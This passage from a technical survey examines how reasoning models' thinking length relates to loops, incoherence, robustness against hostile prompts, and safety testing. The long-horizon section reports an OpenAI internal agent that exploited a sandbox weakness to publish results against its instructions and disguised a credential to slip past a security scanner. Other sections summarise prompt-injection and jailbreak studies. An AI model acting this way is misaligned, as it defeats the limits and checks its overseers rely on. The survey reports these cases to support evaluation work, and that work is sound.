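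The published replies dispute whether the collapse was a failure of reasoning. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of people cannot all cross within the rules in a boat that holds three. He also argued that models cut long answers short on purpose, citing an output in which the model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". When he asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models did very well in under 5,000 tokens, though he acknowledges that he ran too few trials for firm conclusions.

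In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles and the largest towers, but replied that the models' first mistakes came too early for output limits to explain them. An eight-disk tower takes 255 moves, and the typical first error came at around move 40. Giving the models the solution procedure didn't help. The programs Lawsen had the models write show that they knew a general solution, but writing a program doesn't require keeping track of the disks for hundreds of moves.

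Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both arguments on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, so no single answer had to be long. The model still started failing at around eight disks, and it still used fewer tokens per request once the puzzles were too hard for it to solve. This suggests that avoiding long answers was not the whole explanation. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model handled up to 100 pairs with a boat for four but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of moves in a solution was a poor guide to difficulty.

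Unfamiliar length is an unlikely cause of the collapse. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the full Tower of Hanoi solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, less than half the length of the average mathematics example in DeepSeek's fine-tuning data. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles may be scarce on the web, so the models may have rarely encountered them in training. In that case the puzzles' content was unfamiliar, which can be a problem at any thinking length.

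## Detecting loops and unreadable text in long traces

A model that repeats one sentence until it reaches the token limit scores zero, and so does a model cut off one line before the right answer. Accuracy and truncation rates don't distinguish these attempts. A higher limit might let the second model finish, but the first would probably keep repeating itself.

### A test for loops

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if some 30-token sequence occurs in it at least 20 times. Suppose a model keeps writing "So the total is forty. Wait, let me check the total." If every word and punctuation mark is one token, each copy has 14 tokens. The loop's first 30 tokens cover two copies and the first two tokens of a third, and this sequence recurs every 14 tokens. The response counts as looping once the 20th occurrence ends,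 which is 19 × 14 + 30 = 296 tokens into the loop, early in the 22nd copy.

In general, the test needs $19u + 30$ tokens to catch a repeated passage of $u$ tokens. It catches a short sentence quickly, but a 2,000-token derivation would have to repeat for 38,030 tokens before the test caught it. The study limited responses to about 30,000 tokens, so the test would have missed exact loops with a repeated passage longer than about 1,580 tokens.

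A looser test raises too many false alarms. When the researchers looked for 10 tokens repeated 10 times, the share of responses flagged as looping rose from 30% to 84% for one small model and from 4% to 49% for its teacher. They read responses that only the looser test had flagged, and nearly all were false alarms, such as solutions that kept reusing one algebraic expression. Changing the sequence length from 30 to 20 or 40 tokens changed the results by at most 4 percentage points. Some tasks also require repetition, so it's worth running the test on traces known to be correct before trusting it on a new kind of question.

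The test also misses loops in which the wording changes slightly each time. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) splits each trace at blank lines and uses a small language model to turn each chunk into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It flags a chunk if its similarity to an earlier one is at least 0.99. This catches light rewording but can still miss a model repeating the same mistake in different words. An evaluator should also read a sample of the long traces that neither test flags.

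### Which models loop

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on 60 AIME problems, with 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding).

| Model | Looping responses at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
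| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B (teacher of both OpenThinker3 models) | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Within each family trained on the same kind of data, larger models looped less. All nine models looped at low temperatures, and loops became rarer as the temperature rose.

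The OpenThinker3 results are the most informative because these models learned from QwQ-32B's traces. A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would loop as rarely as QwQ-32B does, so the extra loops must come from errors in what the students learned. Greedy responses to the same problem are nearly identical, so the 20 repeats add little information and each figure is based on roughly 60 independent results. The 30% figure therefore has a standard error of about 6 points, far too small to explain the gap between student and teacher.

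Models usually looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its responses to the hardest third of the problems and 13% to the easiest third. The Phi-4 models looped more on easier problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck presenting it, repeating lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." These responses would lower an accuracy score just as failures to solve the problem would.

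### Two ways to get stuck

A model can get stuck when the next useful step is hard to learn and a repetitive one is easy. Say the training traces take an easy step, such as restating a fact, with probability $p$, and otherwise take the one step that makes progress. If the student can't tell the right step from $n-1$ others that are right in other situations, it fits the training data best by spreading the remaining probability equally:

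$$q_{\text{easy}} = p, \qquad q_{\text{each hard step}} = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the teacher chooses the right step with probability 0.7. The student keeps the easy step at 0.3 but gives the right step only 0.14, so greedy decoding takes the easy step. If that step leads back to the same situation, the student will probably choose it again.

The researchers reproduced this with a small Transformer trained on walks through a maze, in which a junction led to five corridors. At each point the training walks moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The network couldn't learn which corridor was right, so under greedy decoding it mostly went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a corridor at random. The right choice was easier to learn with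 shorter corridors, and the loops almost disappeared.

OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on a problem about pairing letters, where it kept restating that each pair is in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the trace just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations from OpenThinker3-1.5B and 50 from its teacher, all at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's contained a useful insight.

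Loops can also start from very small errors. In a second maze experiment, each training walk took one of the five corridors at random and returned to the start after a dead end. A perfect learner would give each corridor a probability of 0.2. The trained network's probabilities were slightly off, and the corridor with the highest probability on one visit to the junction also had the highest on the next visit 80% of the time.

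Lowering the temperature strengthens that slight preference, because sampling at temperature $T$ makes a token's probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is its probability at temperature 1. If the most likely token has probability 0.22 and the other four have 0.195 each, the network picks the most likely one 22% of the time at temperature 1, 46% at 0.1, and always at 0. In the experiment, greedy decoding (temperature 0) reached the goal 44% of the time, and the higher temperatures tested reached it about 99% of the time.

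The network's second choice also tended to stay the same between visits, even though greedy decoding never took it, so the network's choices can't persist only because it copies its own last move.

A loop can become more likely to continue as it repeats, much as earlier errors can make later ones more likely. In a network trained on walks of which one in 1,000 was a pure loop, the probability of jumping back to the start rose toward 1 as the network kept looping.

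### Loops of digits and loops of sentences

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 questions designed to provoke loops. Some ask for roots or quotients to hundreds of digits, and others are puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The paper distinguishes numerical loops, in which a group of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens in total, from statement loops, in which a sentence or group of sentences repeats.

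Numerical loops were common in every type of open model. Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. At temperature 0.6, they affected 4% to 45% of responses from open reasoning models and under 3% of those from other open models.

The study reports no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. The results at temperature 0.6 look different when we separate the two kinds of loop:

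| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |

In both families, statement loops become rarer as the models get larger, while numerical loops don't. Counting both kinds of loop together hides this difference, and so does comparing models from different families.

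Some of the questions are faulty, so the rates should be interpreted with caution. One asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal digits. The answer is exactly 9,999, so a correct response ends in 700 zeros. If the model writes one digit per token, the test would count this as a numerical loop. Another puzzle gives 6,764 as the total number of moves for an 18-disk Tower of Hanoi, but the minimum is 262,143.

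The study's example of a statement loop involves a puzzle about twelve people who each lie or tell the truth. Qwen3-32B found two valid solutions, but it rejected this correct result because it assumed a puzzle should have only one, and it searched for a mistake over and over. Both solutions work because one person, L, claims that at least eight people are lying. If L is honest, eight are lying, and if L is lying, seven are.

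Duan and colleagues think such impasses start most statement loops. Just before a loop, their models produced unusually many words such as "But" and "Wait", and attention to those words was unusually high. The sentences also began to cycle through the same ideas before the wording repeated. After that, attention fell mainly on the start of the text and the most recent tokens. Because the recent tokens were already repetitive, the model assigned a higher probability to repeating them.

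This account fits the traces, but nobody has shown that changing the attention would prevent the loop. The study treats "Wait" as a point of high uncertainty, whereas *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) found that the word had an average probability of 0.88 where it appeared. Both could be right, because that average covers "wait" in general, not just before a loop. But such a high average means that "Wait" alone doesn't show that the model is unsure.

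The same study tried to predict statement loops from the model's internal activations. A simple classifier gives sentence $i$ a score $x_i$, which is higher when the activations look more like those in a loop. The detector then keeps a running total:

$$S_i = \max(0,\ S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here $r$ is the average score in normal traces. One odd sentence raises the total briefly, while several in a row keep raising it. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for three to five sentences, depending on the model.

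The detector caught 64% to 76% of loops before they began, usually well over 1,000 tokens in advance, but it raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal traces. Half of the test traces were loops, which makes these results look better than they would in ordinary use. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the detector caught 74% of loops and wrongly flagged 24% of normal traces. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 traces were going to loop, it would catch 37 and wrongly flag 228, so only about one in seven alarms would be correct.

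### Whether unfamiliar length causes loops

Loops can start at lengths well within the range seen in training. In Pipis and colleagues' experiments, the test mazes were the same size as the training mazes, and the network often began looping on its first visit to the junction. Those walks became unusually long because they looped. On AIME, changing the temperature greatly changed how often a model looped, even though the lengths in its training data stayed the same.

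*Reasoning Cache* reports that traces past the trained length are often repetitive. But a trace that loops will usually run past that length, so we'd expect long traces to contain more loops even if length didn't cause looping.

An evaluator can get around this by recording where each loop starts, then measuring what share of the traces that reach a given stretch without looping begin to loop within it. Suppose a model was trained with a 16,000-token cap. Of 400 traces that reach 8,000 tokens without looping, 20 begin to loop before 16,000, or 5%. Of 100 that reach 16,000 without looping, 15 begin to loop before 24,000, or 15%. Unfamiliar length might explain the increase, but so might difficulty, since the traces still running at 16,000 tokens are probably on harder questions. The evidence that length is responsible would be much stronger if the increase also appeared within individual questions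 and moved when the developer trained a copy of the model with a different cap.

### What higher temperatures and early stops can fix

Raising the temperature usually reduces looping. On LoopBench, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 92% of questions at temperature 0.1, 62% at 0.6 and 19% at 1.0, with other sampling settings loosened too. But Phi-4-reasoning looped on 53%, 41% and 48% at the same temperatures.

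Whether sampling at temperature 1 solves the underlying problem depends on how large the network's learning errors are. In the maze where the errors were small, the network's walks at this temperature were as long as the teacher's. In a version of the harder maze where the training walks included some exploration, they were still 2.7 times as long as the teacher's, because the network escaped the loop but gave the right corridor too little probability.

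Penalties on repeated tokens are less predictable. Xie and colleagues tried three on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at temperature 0.6. A frequency penalty, which grows each time a token appears, cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.8% to 43.8%, which isn't surprising because mathematics must reuse the same digits and symbols. Xie and colleagues consider all three penalties too volatile to use, but their results for the presence penalty, which applies once to any token already used, look much better. Accuracy changed by about a point or less on two tests and rose 4 to 5 points on the other two.

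Another approach stops the loop and lets the model continue. Xie and colleagues use a classifier on the model's activations to detect two repetitive chunks in a row, cut the trace there, and add a prompt to continue with a limited budget. With greedy decoding on GPQA-Diamond, this reduced R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average output from about 13,000 tokens to 6,000, while accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.4%. The method doesn't seem to recover many correct answers, perhaps because most of the loops were on questions the model couldn't solve anyway.

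Stopping a trace without letting the model continue is riskier. At temperature 0.6, doing so lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 37.9% to 29.2%, so some of the stopped traces would have reached the right answer. Prompting the model to continue recovered all or nearly all of this loss, though some traces went back to looping.

Duan and colleagues instead inserted an instruction to conclude. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then finished thinking within 4,000 tokens in 80% of traces with statement loops, or 88% when the early warning triggered the instruction. These figures measure how often the model stopped thinking, not how often its answers were right. Software could end the thinking in every trace by inserting the closing marker.

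None of these methods changes what the model has learned. In the maze with small errors, the researchers removed the cause of the loops by slightly favouring unvisited corridors in the training walks. Greedy decoding then never revisited a corridor and always reached the goal. Nobody knows yet whether a similar change to ordinary reasoning traces would work as well.

### Text that becomes hard to read

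Traces can also become unreadable without looping, for example by switching between languages. In the best-known case, the cause seems to be training pressure. Hu and colleagues report that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning produced language mixing when used alone, and that fine-tuning the model on example traces beforehand fixed it. The resulting model, R1, still writes long traces, so length alone probably isn't the cause. But the comparison doesn't match traces by length, so mixing may still get worse later in a trace.

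Difficulty may matter too. OpenThinker3-1.5B was still trying to work out how to approach the letter-pairing problem when, before its final loop, it wrote "the word is the two letters one, the second the later one." Pipis and colleagues note that earlier research also found less natural text before loops. In such cases, garbled sentences may be an early sign that the model is stuck.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures a trace's readability by its length, by how often it repeats ideas or changes direction, and by whether a weaker model can successfully continue a partial version of it. The length measure can't be used to test whether long traces become harder to read, because it scores every longer trace as less readable by definition. The weaker-model test is more useful, but it is biased because cutting the trace later gives the weaker model more of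 the solution to work with.

To find out what causes unreadable text, an evaluator could divide traces into blocks of 2,000 tokens and measure the share of words in each block that are in a different language from the question. As with accuracy, early and late blocks should come from the same traces. If length is the cause, this share should increase through a trace even on questions the model finds easy. If difficulty is the cause, the share should already be high in the early blocks of traces on hard questions. If training pressure is the cause, the share should increase from one training checkpoint to the next, even in blocks at the same position in traces on the same question.

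## Testing consistency and safety at unusual thinking lengths

An evaluator can find a loop by reading one trace, but needs repeated runs to tell whether a model is unpredictable. A model that gives a wrong answer once may repeat it every time or give a different answer on the next run. The difference matters because taking the most common answer from several runs corrects many erratic mistakes but no consistent ones.

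### Bias, variance and incoherence

Statisticians separate the two kinds of mistake with a bias-variance decomposition. For a multiple-choice question, let $y$ be a list with a 1 for the right option and a 0 for every other option. Let $f$ be a similar list for the answer in one run, and $\hat f$ the average of $f$ over many runs. The Brier score, a common measure of squared error, then splits into two parts:

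$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - f\rVert^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\lVert y - \hat f\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat f - f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much single runs differ from the average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions:

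$$I = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

Suppose two models answer ten four-option questions. The first always gets the same seven right and always picks the same wrong option on each of the other three. The second is right 70% of the time on every question and picks each wrong option 10% of the time.

| | Accuracy | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
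| Consistent model | 70% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0% |
| Erratic model | 70% | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |

A wrong answer adds 2 points of error, one for missing the right option and one for choosing another. Both models are wrong 30% of the time, so their average error is 0.3 × 2 = 0.60. The erratic model's average answer is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which gives a squared bias of 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. The remaining 0.48 is variance. The two models get the same score on an accuracy test, but taking the most common answer from many runs would bring the erratic model close to 100% and leave the consistent one at 70%.

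For behaviour that either happens or doesn't, incoherence has a simpler meaning. If a model fails on item $i$ with probability $r_i$, the error is $r_i$ and the variance is $r_i(1-r_i)$, so

$$I = \frac{\sum_i r_i(1-r_i)}{\sum_i r_i}$$

This is the probability that a failure picked at random disappears when the evaluator runs the same item again.

### The Hot Mess study

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues measured how incoherence changes with thinking length. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in summer 2025, through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The tasks were GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about safety-relevant attitudes, such as how the model regards being shut down.

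They collected at least 30 runs per item. On GPQA and MMLU they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three runs for each, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as random sampling. In the main GPQA results, the Claude and OpenAI models gave a probability for each option, which let them express uncertainty. The main measure for multiple choice was based on logarithms:

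$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln f_c] = -\ln \bar f_c + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar f\,\Vert\, f)\big]$$

Here $f_c$ is the probability given to the right option, $\bar f$ is the geometric mean of the runs' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term on the right corresponds to squared bias and the second is the variance. This measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The researchers replaced zeros with about $10^{-12}$, so a run that gives the right option zero probability has an error of 27.6, compared with 1.4 for a run that gives it 25%. A few overconfident runs could therefore dominate the results, but the trends were the same with the Brier score.

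They compared thinking lengths in three ways. First, they sorted the questions by average thinking length, divided them into equal-sized groups and computed each group's incoherence. Incoherence rose with length for every model and task. At a given length, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same incoherence, although the larger ones were more accurate. For SWE-bench, they counted actions instead of thinking tokens and found the same trend.

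Some of the safety questions were open-ended and had no right answer, so bias was undefined. For these, the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much the lists varied. The answers generally varied more on questions that led to longer thinking. In one of the most extreme multiple-choice cases, a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every run.

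The second comparison was between runs on the same question. The researchers split the runs on each GPQA question at the median thinking length, and the runs on each software problem at the median number of actions. The longer runs were much more incoherent than the shorter ones, but about as accurate.

The third comparison varied the requested budget on GPQA, from 1,024 to about 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4 and from low to high effort for the OpenAI models. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and naturally long runs.

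Averaging several runs reduced incoherence more reliably. Averaging the probabilities from up to 32 runs of o4-mini reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of runs and left the bias unchanged. Averaging four runs of the invented erratic model would cut its variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and its incoherence from 80% to 50%. Averaging is harder for an agent, because many actions can't be undone and tried again.

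### What the rise in incoherence means

Critics of the study object that incoherence is a share of the error and does not measure its size. A model that is right 99% of the time on every question, and otherwise picks the same wrong option, has an incoherence of 99%. Its error is 0.02, a thirtieth of the error of either model in the table. A model that is always wrong in the same way has an incoherence of 0%. Hägele and colleagues accept the distinction in their blog post, where they explain that they chose the measure to study what errors look like separately from how often they occur. Reports of incoherence should therefore also give the error, squared bias and variance.

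It is also hard to infer from this measure why a model failed. A model may give the same wrong answer every time because it lacks a fact, without pursuing any goal. If a model deliberately works against its instructions in one run out of a hundred, nearly all of that error counts as variance. The blog post presents the results as some evidence that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals that nobody trained for. This claim extrapolates from exams and coding tests to much more capable systems, and the evidence for that step is weak. The researchers say that their method needs tasks with well-defined targets, which limits what it can show about open-ended or hidden goals.

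Difficulty confounds the first comparison, as the paper acknowledges, because models think longer on harder questions. But harder tasks don't necessarily produce more incoherence. On a single pass-or-fail test, incoherence equals the pass rate, so if longer tasks lowered the pass rate equally on every test, incoherence would tend to fall. On SWE-bench, both error and incoherence rose with the number of actions, so the failures on longer tasks must have been less concentrated in tests that the model always failed.

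Splitting each question's runs by length controls for the question's difficulty, but not for confusion during a particular run, which can make that run both longer and more erratic. Some questions may also allow plausible long arguments for several options but plausible short arguments for only one. On SWE-bench, the researchers stopped any run that reached 250 messages or an hour and scored it as if the agent had changed nothing, so the cut-off may cause some of the variation among long runs.

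Requested budgets are the cleanest of the three comparisons, and incoherence mostly fell as those budgets grew. The study is good evidence that an unusually long trace is a warning sign of an erratic answer, but not that giving a model more time makes it erratic. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help by leaving room for backtracking and correction. They looked for signs of this by counting "Wait" in Qwen3's traces, but found no clear pattern.

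The study also can't show that unfamiliar length is the cause, because the researchers had no training logs and the models wrote most of the traces without any pressure to continue. Their toy experiment suggests that incoherence can rise even at familiar lengths. They trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that approaches the lowest point of a curve step by step, using examples from runs of 4,096 steps. When the networks then ran on their own for 2,048 steps, their incoherence rose along the way, although they never exceeded the length of the training runs. Small errors carried the networks to different places, and they had no long text to lose track of because each prediction used only the current position.

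Another objection is that a single number combines several kinds of failure. An agent might forget an early instruction, fail to look up information it needed, or weigh the same considerations differently from one run to the next. An evaluator can partly separate these by rerunning failures with the instruction repeated just before the decision, and then with a prompt to gather more information. If a failure persists after both changes, the model's judgement is the more likely cause.

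Results also depend on what "coherence" means. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether models' probability judgements fit together. For instance, the stated chance that a flight is late should equal the average of its chances of being late in rain and in dry weather, weighted by how likely each kind of weather is. The two most coherent models in this sense thought the least, using about 400 and 500 tokens per answer. Within each model, the wording that drew more thinking didn't make the judgements more or less coherent. A model whose answers vary a lot between runs doesn't necessarily have contradictory beliefs.

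### Resistance to hostile prompts

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 OpenAI study, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested whether o1-preview and o1-mini get better at noticing manipulation when they have more time to think, as developers often hope. Some tasks had a clear rule, such as doing a sum while ignoring any instructions in a marked part of the prompt. Others were requests for harmful information, where human judges often disagreed about what broke the rules.

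On the clear tasks, asking for more thinking usually made attacks less successful, in many cases reducing their success to almost zero. More thinking made little difference when an automated attacker could keep rewording harmful requests. The researchers attributed this to ambiguity in the rules, since the attacker often found a version that was arguably acceptable to answer.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of requested thinking, without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful attacks per level, and the researchers then tried each attack at the other levels.

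| Requested level | 1 (least thinking) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Attacks from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The lowest level was clearly the weakest. Each percentage is based on only 80 attacks, so we can't distinguish the top three levels in the bottom row. The comparison may also make the higher levels look stronger than they are, because each level faced a different set of attacks. Level 1 faced attacks that had beaten levels 2 to 5, while a quarter of the attacks tried on level 5 were only known to work on level 1.

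Thinking that ran long on its own again looked worse than long thinking that was requested. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of runs than in runs of median length. The researchers describe these long runs as unproductive and warn that attackers might provoke them. They also found that attackers could sometimes get a model to think less, which made it easier to manipulate. It therefore makes sense to monitor for both unusually long and unusually short thinking.

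A very short thinking budget can also make a model look safer than it is. In some tests, attacks succeeded more often when the model thought a little more, then less often as thinking increased further. The researchers believe that with the least thinking, the model couldn't work out how to do what the attacker wanted.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models, using budget forcing to set thinking budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. As the budget grew, QwQ-32B went from ignoring instructions planted in a document about 35% of the time to about 75%, and from keeping a secret in its prompt about 60% of the time to about 80%. Refusal rates for harmful requests hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B's stayed at around 70%. The prompts stated explicitly which instructions to ignore, so part of the gain may come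 from giving the models enough time to apply that rule.

The results reversed when the researchers judged the thinking traces themselves. On the planted instructions, the 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model went from about 90% safe at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Longer text simply has more room for something unwanted. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of starting an unsafe passage, the chance of at least one such passage is

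$$1-(1-0.0001)^{L}$$

which is 1% for a trace of 100 tokens and 80% for one of 16,000. This count ignores the final answer, so a trace can fail even if the model goes on to do the right thing. It matters most when users can see the trace, or when the model can use tools while it is still thinking.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers an explanation for why the benefit varies. It found that extra thinking helps more when the attacked input resembles the training data and when the model was already robust. This leaves open whether it also matters how closely the thinking length matches those seen in training.

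### Decisions that come early in the trace

Longer thinking can't improve a decision the model has already made. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied whether four open models refused 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones. They sampled eight traces per prompt, cut each after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length, and generated eight final responses from each cut. If a share $q$ of those responses were refusals, they scored the remaining uncertainty as $4q(1-q)$, which is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average score was below 0.2 after 20% of the trace and fell further at later cuts.

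The traces often seemed to switch between refusing and complying, but about 74% of these apparent switches came when at least 95% of sampled responses already had the same outcome. An evaluator shouldn't assume that a long, careful-looking discussion of the risks affected the decision.

The researchers also ran each prompt 32 times with thinking on and 32 times with it off. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same majority outcome in both settings. Where thinking changed the outcome, no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The Qwen, Olmo and Phi models tended to comply more with both kinds, and gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more of both. If the test had used only harmful requests, thinking would have appeared to make gpt-oss-20b safer, and the extra refusals of harmless requests would have gone unnoticed.

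### Matching the tests to deployment

A safety result applies to the settings at which the evaluator measured it, so a refusal rate measured at high effort may not hold at low effort. Wu and colleagues tested up to 16,000 thinking tokens, which was also the largest Claude budget in the Hot Mess study, but *Reasoning Cache* gave gpt-oss 64,000 tokens for ordinary mathematics. To check whether a developer's safety tests match deployment, readers of a system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's tests) need to know the effort setting or thinking budget, the total output limit, the thinking lengths the model actually reached, and the range of settings open to customers.

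Changing a model's thinking setting can also change other settings. *HireWatch* (2026), which tests compliance with US employment law, compared three models with thinking off and at low and high effort. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, turning thinking on also raised the temperature from 0 to 1, so the difference between its results with thinking off and on can't be attributed to thinking alone. The study also confirmed that all three models thought more at high effort than at low, which would be a useful check in other studies.

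The mismatch can be larger for agents that work for hours or weeks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. In one case, the model's instructions were to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then made the public submission. Earlier models had given up instead. In another case, the model disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions.

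OpenAI attributes these incidents to persistence, meaning the model kept trying after its first attempts failed, not to the length of any one thinking trace. An agent can work for a week using thousands of short traces, and a model can write a 60,000-token trace about a geometry problem without taking any action. More actions mean more opportunities for harm, even if the model behaves the same way each time. If each action has a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance is 0.05% over a run of 5 actions and 39% over a run of 5,000. In the incidents, the risk per action was probably not constant, because the model learned from each failed attempt.

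According to the post, OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and training the new model to remember them helped it follow them for longer. This resembles the loss of early information in a long trace. But a long run also contains tool results and a changing environment, so evaluators should test forgetting in long runs and in long traces separately.

### A test plan

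The basic design is to run the same prompts at several thinking budgets and report how often each unwanted behaviour occurs. Useful budgets include one short enough to cut off most traces, the deployment default, the highest setting customers can choose, and one above the training cap if the evaluator knows that cap. The temperature, system prompt and serving software should stay the same across budgets. The prompts should include both harmless and harmful requests, and the results for each budget should include every run, regardless of how long the model thought.

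Runs that end without an answer need their own category. A model that reaches its output limit before replying has neither complied with a harmful request nor refused it. If the evaluator counts such runs as safe, the smallest budget may appear safest.

The number of runs depends on how rare the behaviour is. If it occurs independently in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is $1 - 0.99^n$. To make that chance 95%, we need

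$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

or 299 runs at each budget.

| Runs at one budget | Chance of seeing a 1% behaviour at least once |
|---|---|
| 30 | 26% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 299 | 95% |
| 459 | 99% |

The Hot Mess study used 30 runs per question, which would usually be too few to catch such a behaviour on any single question. The researchers checked that 30 runs give stable averages over a whole test, and noted that more runs will find more of the rare answers to individual questions.

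Seeing a behaviour is much easier than measuring its rate. Three cases in 300 runs give an estimate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 2.9%. If 299 runs produce no cases, the rate is probably below 1%, though it may not be zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% between two thinking budgets, an evaluator needs about 2,300 runs at each budget. Detecting a rise from 1% to 5% takes about 280 at each.

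These figures assume independent runs, but repeated runs on one prompt usually aren't independent evidence about other prompts. Suppose a model misbehaves every time on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. With 30 runs on each of ten prompts, the chance of including at least one bad prompt is less than 10%. With one run on each of 300 prompts, it is 95%, so it is better to start with many prompts and few repeats.

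Repeated runs are more useful after a failure. Suppose three of 300 prompts produce an unwanted action, and the evaluator runs each of the three another 20 times. If the action recurs in 57 of the 60 new runs, the estimated incoherence is 5%, and the problem lies in how the model handles those prompts. If it recurs in only 3 of the 60, the estimate is 95%, and similar failures could turn up on many prompts that passed. Three prompts are too few for a precise figure, but enough to tell these two situations apart. The new runs shouldn't count towards the original estimate of a 1% failure rate, because the evaluator chose those prompts for having failed.

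At such low rates, an automatic grader's mistakes also matter. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of good runs will produce about three false alarms in 300 runs, as many as there are real cases. Someone should read every flagged run and a sample of the others. Measuring four behaviours at five budgets also gives 20 separate 95% confidence intervals, and on average one will miss the true rate by chance. Evaluators should repeat the test with fresh runs before acting on a surprising result at a single budget.

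For long-running agents, each test run should last as long as it would in deployment, and the evaluator should judge the whole sequence of actions as well as each step. Replaying past incidents is useful, but one replay without the misbehaviour is weak evidence that a fix worked. OpenAI notes that its replays don't always reproduce the misbehaviour, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the original environment. If an incident recurred in only 20% of replays before a fix, and the fix had no effect, the evaluator would need 14 replays to have about a 95% chance of seeing it again.

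## Training a model to handle a wider range of lengths

If tests show that a model works well at only a narrow range of thinking lengths, the developer can change its training. The developer first decides how to score attempts that reach the rollout cap, then which questions to train on, what schedule to follow in raising the cap, and whether to tell the model its budget.

### Scoring attempts that reach the cap

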